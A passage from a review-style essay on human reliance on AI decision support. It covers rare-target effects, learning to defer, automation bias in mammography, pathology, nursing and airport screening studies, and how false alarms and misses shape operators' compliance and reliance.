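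Rare targets may also affect people differently when they monitor a continuous display than when they search still images. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images in which 10%, 15% or 20% were targets. Sensitivity was lower when targets were rarer, but Caruso and colleagues did not find this for visual search. On a radar display or a patient monitor, rarity may therefore make operators worse at telling targets from non-targets, as well as more cautious about reporting them.

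Adding more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements of the same items reduced misses in most conditions. But in one study at 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their answers increased misses. If three people each independently have a 60% chance of missing a target, the majority will miss it about 65% of the time.

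Feedback strongly influences the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was nearly one standard deviation larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, though the estimate was imprecise. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In experiments on blood cells and road hazards, the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

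Airport screeners and radiologists rarely find out whether they were right after each item, so laboratory studies that give this feedback may overstate the problem. But screeners and radiologists can still learn that targets are rare, for example from training or from years of rarely finding one.

### How an AI filter changes prevalence

Consider 100,000 items with 400 targets. An AI catches 95% of the targets and flags 0.6% of the harmless items.

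| | AI flags | AI clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Non-targets | 600 | 99,000 | 99,600 |
| Share that are targets | 39% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Before the AI was introduced, one item in 250 was a target. Among the items the AI has cleared, about one in 4,950 is. An operator who inspects 1,000 cleared items a day would come across a target about once a working week. Nobody knows how far the miss rate would rise at that prevalence, because most experiments have tested much higher ones.

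To work out the possible loss, suppose the operator detects 80% of targets unaided and accepts all of the AI's correct flags.

| | Targets detected, of 400 |
|---|---|
| Operator without AI | 320 |
| With AI, operator ignores cleared items | 380 |
| With AI, operator checks cleared items and detects 40% of targets there | 388 |
| With AI, operator checks cleared items and detects 80% of targets there | 396 |

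Here, a complacent operator using the AI detects 16 fewer targets than one who checks everything, but 60 more than a diligent operator without AI. If the AI is worse than the person, a complacent operator detects fewer targets than they would alone. For example, with an AI that catches only 70% of targets, an operator who ignores the items it clears would detect 280, compared with 320 alone.

An AI filter can also make targets more common in the human's share of the work. In "learning to defer", the AI decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three such methods on chest X-rays. Images with a collapsed lung made up 3.21% of the training data. When the AI passed on about a tenth of the images, these included 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test images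 as in the training data, about 12% to 15% of the radiologist's images would show one.

The researchers then tested whether a lopsided set of deferred cases affects human judgement. They had 226 people look at 150 galaxy images that an AI had deferred and classify each as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the set, and participants got no feedback.

People missed more smooth galaxies when these were common, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more of whichever class is rare. They correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the set was balanced and 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. The difference between 79% and 72% was not statistically significant, but the drop to 62% was. Accuracy didn't change during the task, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

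Pesenti and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which the answer is B so many times in a row that students start to doubt themselves and switch. In the two lopsided groups, participants who changed their answer were more often wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This did not happen in the balanced group. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

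The result fits the evidence on feedback, since these participants had no way to learn that one class was rare. A baggage screener already knows that knives are rare, and an operator who knows the AI has cleared an item has even more reason to expect no target. Such operators seem more likely to miss targets than to report ones that aren't there, but this experiment didn't test people with that knowledge. Its participants were also untrained, and even in the balanced group they misclassified a quarter of the galaxies.

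### When less checking is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had accused operators of complacency without establishing how often those operators should have checked the automation. Even an operator who divides attention optimally among several displays will miss some failures. If the automation rarely fails, the best strategy may be to check it only occasionally.

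Simple arithmetic shows when this defence holds. Looking at a cleared item is worthwhile if

p × h × L > t

where p is the probability that the item contains a target, h is the probability that a look will find it, L is the cost of a miss in hours of the operator's time, and t is the time a look takes.

If one in 1,000 items the AI clears contains a target, and a check takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of targets, the operator needs 1,250 checks, on average, to prevent one miss. Those checks take 25,000 seconds, so checking is worthwhile only if preventing a miss is worth more than about 7 hours of work. If checking also leads the operator to stop 1% of harmless items by mistake, and each mistake takes ten minutes to sort out, the threshold rises to about 9 hours. For the AI in the table above, which misses far fewer targets, the threshold is about 34 hours even without such mistakes.

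Someone who sorts routine paperwork could reasonably skip these checks. But missing a cancer or a bomb on an aircraft is far worse than spending 34 hours on checks, so the rule seems to require medical and airport screeners to check everything.

The time spent checking cleared items might prevent more misses if it were spent elsewhere. The operator would need 550 hours to look at all 99,000 cleared items and would find about 16 targets, or one every 34 hours. If there is a backlog of scans that neither a person nor an AI has read, with the original prevalence of one in 250, the operator would find a target there every 1.7 hours. High stakes would then be a reason to read the backlog before checking the cleared items.

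The defence also assumes that the operator knows how often the AI misses a target, and most don't. Someone who has carefully checked 1,000 cleared items without finding an error can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the break-even point falls from 7 hours to 2.3. An operator who has stopped checking learns nothing more about the rate, and the AI seems to have a perfect record because its errors are in the items nobody opened.

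The error rate can also change without warning, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or a smuggler learns what the software misses, so a low past rate is a poor reason to skip checks.

Even an accurate average miss rate can mislead operators about which scans to check. If a tenth of the scans are blurred and contain nine tenths of the AI's misses, checking a blurred scan breaks even when a miss would lose about 46 minutes, while checking a clear one breaks even only when a miss would lose over 60 hours. An operator who checks both kinds equally seldom may be checking too few blurred scans and too many clear ones. The effect of reduced checking therefore depends on which scans people skip as well as how many.

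Finally, skipping a check makes sense only if the operator can use the time saved. If the operator's mind wanders during those 20 seconds, as the pilots' did, the check would have taken very little time away from other work. The person who saves the time may also not be the one harmed by a miss. A tired screener benefits from skipping a bag, but the passengers bear the risk. Skipping a check can therefore be sensible for the operator but complacent by the standard of the people the operator protects.

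### Less effort with a better AI

If people adjust their effort to the AI's quality, a better AI should make them work less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate. Those with an AI knew its quality before they started.

According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters with AI that was 75% accurate outperformed those with AI that was 85% accurate. The group with the less accurate AI spent more time on each application and was less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua described people with the better AI as at risk of "falling asleep at the wheel".

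Collins (2024) argues in *Human-AI collaboration* that Dell'Acqua's experiment doesn't support the popular reading that good AI makes people decide worse. He calculated the share of correct interview decisions from the results in Dell'Acqua's working paper.

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Lower-quality AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Higher-quality AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two AI groups differed by one percentage point. The statistically significant difference came from another measure, which accounted for the recruiters' confidence, and it only just passed the usual threshold after Dell'Acqua added further controls.

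Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Dell'Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording could have changed people's behaviour even if the numbers had no effect.

Blind obedience is also unlikely to be the full explanation. Recruiters given the 85% accurate AI were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have departed from its recommendation in at least 10.6% of decisions, or nearly five résumés out of 44. Collins concludes that they weren't "asleep" enough, and that organisations should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

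He is more willing to believe that the recruiters reduced their time and effort. That seems right. They probably tried less hard with the better AI, but the experiment gives little reason to think this made their decisions worse. The experiment also had no long stretches without a target, since every résumé needed a decision.

### Less searching and better detection

Radiologists can look at less of an image and become more accurate when they use AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read with and without an AI that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 1 to 100.

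| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Hit rate | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Correct rejections | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The increase in the area under the curve was statistically significant, but the changes in hit rate and correct rejections were not, although the change in hit rate came close. The radiologists spent more time looking at lesions and looked at about a seventh less of the breast. Their reading time hardly changed, so hurrying doesn't explain the reduced coverage.

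In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that radiologists felt reassured about normal cases when the AI's score was low and took a more careful second look when it was high. Searching a smaller area does not in itself meet the definition of complacency. If the AI's marks are good, it makes sense to spend more time on them and less on the rest of the breast.

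But reassurance is harmful when the AI gives a cancer a low score. Gommers acknowledges the danger of over-reliance but says the risk of wrong AI information is relatively low because AI can read mammograms about as well as radiologists. A low error rate doesn't show whether a radiologist who trusts the AI will notice its errors.

The averages over all 75 cancers also don't show whether radiologists still look in the right place when a low AI score has reassured them. If the AI had given low scores to 5% of the cancers, only about four cases would test this. Half of the women in the study had cancer, so the radiologists had far more reason to keep looking than in a screening clinic, where almost every mammogram is normal.

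## Errors people make when a suggestion is wrong

A radiologist who searches less of the breast because an AI has marked the suspicious part is less accurate only when the AI is wrong. Good systems are rarely wrong, so researchers who want to measure this effect have to collect or invent cases where they are.

### Omission and commission errors

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates its two errors, omission and commission. A pilot makes an omission error when no alert sounds and the pilot fails to correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows. The example of a commission error comes from a 1992 simulation by Mosier's group, in which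 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the good engine.

In both examples the pilot had evidence that contradicted the automation. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as part of the definition. If the altimeter had failed too, the pilot's mistake would not count as biased. They also exclude evidence that the operator could not realistically have used, for example because the workload was unreasonable.

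### Looking at the evidence and still deferring

Some operators follow a wrong suggestion because they never checked it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias and acknowledge that it overlaps with complacency. They call it strong automation bias when the operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the suggestion anyway. Getting people to look more often would help only with the weak form.

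Experts sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that a common genetic test needs. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's estimate led an expert to change a wrong answer to a correct one.

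Deference to the AI probably doesn't explain all of the 7%. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and one who wrote 24% in the first session might well have written 27% in the second without any AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so nobody knows how many estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway. However, the 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher.

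Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more common. When the experts had to hurry, their wrong estimates were further from the truth and closer to the AI's.

A trust game gives cleaner evidence because the players formed their own view just before they received advice. In this experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), as described by Jovchevski and colleagues, players saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as an expert's made no significant difference.

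It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to other people. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, by Pearson, Dror and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with the guidance on about 47 of 80 faces when they thought it came from people and 48 when they thought it came from an AI, and the difference was not reliable. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary tendency to follow advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

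Following wrong advice can also be reasonable. Suppose a radiologist thinks a shadow has a 30% chance of being cancer and would call back any patient above 10%. She consults an AI that marks 90% of cancers and 5% of healthy cases, and it doesn't mark this one. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, the chance of cancer falls to about 4%, and she is right not to call the patient back. About one such patient in 23 will have cancer, and that case will look like automation bias in the data.

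Even an operator who gives an AI's suggestions the right weight will miss more of the cancers that the AI misses than the same person would alone. Lower detection of those cancers shows that the suggestions influenced the operator. To show that the influence was excessive, a researcher also needs to know how much weight the suggestions deserved.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the drop among breast-screening readers while tracking their eyes. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

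The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 healthy cases, it had put false marks on 14 and left six unmarked.

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Correct rejections for the 14 healthy cases with false marks | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
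| Length of a fixation, healthy cases with false marks | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

All four changes were statistically significant. The typical reader detected ten of the 14 missed cancers alone and only five or six with the AI. (The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract gives them for the false marks.)

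Readers called back fewer healthy women when shown the AI's false marks, even though following those marks would have meant calling back more. Low scores on the marks may have reassured readers about regions that already looked suspicious. AuntMinnie shows a healthy mammogram with three false marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

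The order of the sessions allows another explanation. Everyone read without AI first, and in the second session readers called back fewer women, both with and without cancer. The same pattern would appear if readers had generally become stricter between sessions about whom to call back. Starting half the readers with the AI would have largely cancelled out such a shift. There are two reasons to doubt that it explains the whole result. Any memory of the images should have helped readers find the cancers the second time. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also quotes the researchers as reporting that gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, whereas a general shift would probably have affected all the cases.

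The change in gaze is too small to explain the missed cancers by itself. Readers' fixation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or from about 14 fixations to 13 over half a minute, yet they lost nearly half of their hits. Taib and colleagues write that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions, but the drop fits at least as well with readers looking at the lesion and deciding it was harmless. A study could distinguish these explanations by comparing how often readers fixated on the cancers they missed, with and without the AI.

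The test set was also very different from a screening clinic. Two thirds of the women had cancer, and the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. It marked 65% of the cancers and put false marks on 70% of the healthy cases, so a mark without its score did not help readers tell the two apart. The readers could not have known this beforehand, and Hall notes that they had little experience with such software. In a clinic the AI would be right far more often, so readers would have better reason to trust it when it marked nothing. They might then miss an even larger share of the cancers it overlooks, but it would overlook fewer.

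Whether the AI still helps overall depends on how many cancers it marks and how much the marks improve detection. Suppose it marks 90 of 100 cancers and readers' hit rate on the other ten falls by 32 percentage points. Readers would miss about three more of those ten, so the AI would have to raise their hit rate on the marked cancers by more than 3.6 points to help overall. With the mix of marked and unmarked cancers in this experiment, the gain would have to be about 17 points.

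### Patients with a misleading risk score

The same trade between frequent gains and rarer losses appears in patient monitoring. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive-care cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked with four versions of the display:

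- no AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that pointed out relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Morey and colleagues report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants judged patients 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading AI predictions than without AI, and 53% to 67% better with the most accurate ones.

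The percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their average concern for emergencies and for other patients without AI. They don't count errors, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose average concern without AI was 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of four points. If a misleading prediction lowered concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 3, that would be 100% worse, because participants would rate the patient like a typical non-emergency. At 120% worse, concern would fall below that level, to 2.2. An improvement of 60% would raise it from 7 to 9.4.

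The scale may account for some of the imbalance between gains and losses. In this example, concern about an emergency patient can rise by only three points but fall by seven. AI Frontiers gives another reason. The algorithm struggled with cases that nurses found easy on their own, so its errors came where their performance could drop the most.

An average improvement can hide the harm from misleading predictions. The middles of the two ranges are a 60% gain from a good prediction and a 108% loss from a misleading one. At those values, if one prediction in ten is misleading, the average is still a 43% improvement, and it stays positive until more than a third of the predictions mislead. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the system, even though one patient in ten would get a worse judgement than before, including some emergencies that now looked routine.

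For this reason the researchers test people and AI together and report results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately well or badly. They call this method Joint Activity Testing. Most evaluations measure the AI alone or give one overall score for the pair. The researchers have an interest in the method's success because they developed it and are building software for it, but the arithmetic supports their approach.

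Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that the bar "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker influence. The section on measures that keep people checking discusses whether better explanations could help.

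The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient, so the researchers don't attribute the results to laziness. This is closer to strong automation bias than to complacency. The participants were mostly students judging ten cases on a screen, whereas a nurse on a night shift has to notice the patient in the first place and has other work to do. Ten cases can also include only a few bad predictions, so the size of the loss may depend heavily on which patients the researchers chose.

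### Marks in the wrong place

A wrong mark can do harm even when the operator rejects it. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners, who searched X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. They analysed the results of 99. Simulated detection software drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, but it could not recognise guns or knives, like the explosives detectors the researchers modelled it on.

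Each screener judged 534 bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The software drew a frame around 48 of the bombs and made 32 false alarms. The three groups of screeners differed only in where those false alarms fell. In one group, all 32 were on harmless bags. In another, all 32 were on bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, which the researchers call miscues. The third group had 16 of each.

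Both groups that saw miscues missed more knives than the group that saw none, by about eight percentage points. Guns are easier to recognise, and the results for them were less consistent. Screeners detected bombs equally well in all three groups, at 90% to 93%.

The eight-point loss is an average over all the knives, but in the group with only miscues, just half of the bags with knives had a frame. If detection was unaffected in the unframed bags, it fell by about 16 points in the framed ones. The mixed group saw half as many miscues and detected knives no better, so the number of miscues can't be the full explanation. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned that a wrong frame meant there was another weapon in the bag. In the mixed group, as at a real checkpoint, a wrong frame could also appear when there was no weapon.

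This error doesn't fit neatly under omission or commission. The screeners did not mistake the framed item for a bomb, since they could usually tell correct frames from wrong ones. Nor were they relying on the absence of an alarm, because the software had framed something in the bag and was not meant to detect knives. Huegli and colleagues think that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Response times did not differ between the groups, so the time screeners spent on the frame may also have left less for the rest of the bag.

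Too much trust is an unlikely cause, because the screeners rated their trust in the software at only about 3 out of 7. Warning screeners not to trust the frames might therefore change little. The damage could be greater at an airport, where weapons are much rarer than forbidden items were in this experiment, which put them in 24% of bags. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students viewing greyscale images missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place.

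### Wrong all-clears and wrong alerts

Taib and colleagues advise vendors to concentrate on reducing the AI's misses, because readers may dismiss its false marks. This is plausible, since a reader can examine a mark and reject it, but can find a miss only by searching the whole image as if there were no AI.

Radiology residents in Turkey showed a similar pattern. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimate was right for some residents and wrong for others. When the AI gave a cancer a falsely low risk, early-stage residents chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right, a drop of 44 points. When it gave a benign case a falsely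 high risk, they also chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 76%, a drop of 28 points. However, each percentage is based on only 25 answers, and the type of case did not significantly predict who followed the wrong estimate.

Other experiments found that wrong alerts substantially increase errors. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for weak, bulging spots in brain arteries, with and without an AI. When the AI flagged a harmless piece of artery, the three least experienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 readings, compared with nine without the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% in the simpler scenarios.

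Differences in study setup explain some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues first showed their readers five examples in which the AI was right, to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The readers in Taib's experiment saw a score beside each mark, and the score could be low. A false alert is harder to dismiss when it follows a run of correct ones and comes with no sign of doubt.

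An operator may also act on an alert without believing it. Two of the radiologists in Kim's experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up a flagged spot for legal reasons even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. This is a commission error in the records, but the cause is fear of a lawsuit. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count such cases as automation bias, and better judgement by the radiologist would not prevent them.

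The total harm from each type of error depends on how often it occurs and how much it sways readers. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and it produces 495 false alerts and fails to flag ten patients. If readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on the unflagged cases, as in Taib's experiment, they miss about three more patients. If they react to false alerts like Kim's least experienced readers, they order about 200 needless scans. The AI's misses then do more harm than its false alerts only if one missed patient matters more than about 60 needless scans. That is easy to accept for a fast-growing cancer but less obvious for a small aneurysm that may never burst. If the readers were like Kim's most experienced ones, the false alerts would add no scans.

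The evidence suggests that an AI's misses mislead skilled readers more than its false alerts do, but not that misses always do more harm. Lowering the AI's threshold to reduce misses also slows reading, because it produces more marks. In Taib's experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. If many of the extra marks are false, they can also cause the cry-wolf effect.

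### Whether expertise protects

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 27 radiologists that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI, but the researchers had made them up. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Every group did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, but the most experienced radiologists' performance dropped the least.

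| Experiment and measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings, with right and then wrong suggestions | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: harmless spots rated certainly clear, without AI and then with a false flag | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct next step, with right and then wrong estimates | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

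The rows aren't directly comparable because Kim and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with no AI, while the other two studies compared them with right suggestions, which may have raised the starting figure. The groups are also small, with three readers each in Kim's experiment and ten in Dusunceli Atman's, where the "most experienced" readers were fourth- and fifth-year residents. Still, all three studies show the same pattern, and Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI.

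Equally strong evidence suggests that experience does not prevent these errors. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still lost 32 points on the cancers the AI missed. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Morey and colleagues write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But their experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about highly experienced staff.

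Much of this conflict disappears if expertise protects people's judgement of a finding better than their search for one. Kim's experts had to decide whether a flagged spot was an aneurysm, and their years of looking at arteries prepared them well for that. The senior residents in Turkey read reports that already described every finding, so they had nothing to search for. They chose the right step for 96% of cancers despite a falsely low risk estimate. Taib's readers and Mosier's pilots had to notice something without being alerted to it. Dratsch's results don't fit as well, since even the very experienced radiologists, who were judging whole images, went wrong on most of the mammograms with a false rating. No experiment here varied both the type of error and the level of expertise with enough people to settle the matter.

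Less experienced readers also have good reasons to follow an AI's suggestions. The novices in Kim's study detected 69% of aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, though their share of correct rejections fell from 81% to 66%. The experts already detected 94% alone, so they had almost nothing to gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports the same pattern for junior doctors in general, who benefit most from correct alerts but can also be harmed most by wrong ones. A novice who ignored the AI would make fewer commission errors but would again miss nearly a third of the aneurysms.

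Experts seem better at noticing that something is wrong. In Dusunceli Atman's experiment, senior residents gave the correct risk estimates a median confidence of 5 out of 5 and the wrong ones 1, while early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. Confidence in one's own answer is a less useful guide. Rosbach's pathologists relied less on the AI if they had been confident in their unaided estimates, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The AI's suggestions may themselves have made them more confident.

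Long experience with a particular AI could even make errors more likely. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in an editorial quoted by Hall that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. They would still be skilled at reading mammograms, but would decide when to trust the AI based on how it performed before the update.

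## False alarms and missed alerts

Lowering an AI's alert threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms. Whether this helps depends on how operators respond to alerts and what they do when there are none.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer of Ben-Gurion University suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people may trust a warning system in two separate ways: compliance, when it gives an alert, and reliance, when it is silent. For example, a cockpit light might warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A compliant pilot turns on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and a reliant pilot doesn't look for signs of ice while it is off. Meyer developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

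Meyer argued that compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV. When the light is on, the probability of ice is the PPV, even if the light sometimes fails to come on. When the light is off, the probability of ice is 1 − NPV, even if the light has given false alarms in the past.

This doesn't mean that people should respond to alerts in proportion to the PPV. A pilot with nothing but the light to go on should respond if

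PPV × M > (1 − PPV) × F

where M is the cost of ignoring a true alert and F the cost of responding to a false one. If M is 50 times F, the pilot should respond to every alert as long as the PPV is above about 2%, and to none if it is lower. But people often respond to about 70% of alerts when about 70% are true, a habit called probability matching that Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes. If the alerts are worth responding to at all, this wastes three true alerts in ten.

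Meyer's prediction is hard to test outside the laboratory because changing the threshold changes both values at once. Experimenters have to vary one value while holding the other fixed.

### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

In an experiment published in 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone while an alarm monitored its gauges for system failures. When the alarm missed more failures, only reliance suffered, as expected from Meyer's argument. When it gave more false alarms, compliance suffered, and reliance seemed to suffer too. Schuler counts this result as evidence that compliance and reliance are largely independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) instead treat it as a hint that they aren't, but one that the measurements were too insensitive to confirm.

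In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), from the same laboratory, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for camouflaged objects and monitor gauges, and recorded where the pilots looked. Two of the four groups had an alarm that was 60% reliable. For one group it gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and for the other it gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

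| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges, when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures watched the gauges more, and still looked at them promptly when the alarm sounded. Pilots whose alarm mostly gave false alarms took almost as long to look as pilots with no alarm at all. These results fit Meyer's account. But the false-alarm group also spent about twice as much time looking at the gauges as the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that false alarms had made them trust their own alarm less when it was silent, too.

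That evidence is weak because their alarm did miss one failure, which could justify some extra looking. The researchers had also told pilots which kind of error to expect. This may explain why only three false alarms had such a large effect.

Dixon and colleagues designed a stronger test. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting object on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. A synthesised voice announced failures to three of the four groups. Each of the two faulty aids made 32 errors, all of one kind.

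| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Response time after a true alert (no aid: on the same trials) | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses didn't slow responses to true alerts, but with false alarms students took about four times as long to respond. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet in the seconds before any alert, they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

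Another possible explanation is that the students looked at the gauge to prepare for the next alert. The researchers mention this but doubt it, because these students took longer to decide once an alert came, when preparation should have made them faster. But this aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, and nearly half of those alerts were false. The safe range also changed every trial, so a student who expected to check an alert had good reason to read the new range first. The long decision times may only show that these students had to check their alerts, while students whose alerts were always right did not. Some of what looks like lower reliance could therefore be a result of lower compliance.

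Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used a task that didn't require divided attention. Sixty students judged whether blurred grids of digits contained a 3, which half the grids did. In some blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") appeared two seconds before each grid. Neither cue was always right. Two groups had the same PPV (the share of red cues that were correct) but different NPVs (the share of green cues that were correct), 75% in one group and 95% in the other. Two other groups had the same NPV but PPVs of 75% and 95%.

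The researchers measured how far each cue moved the student's criterion, c, from its value in blocks without cues:

compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

reliance = c after a green cue − c without cues

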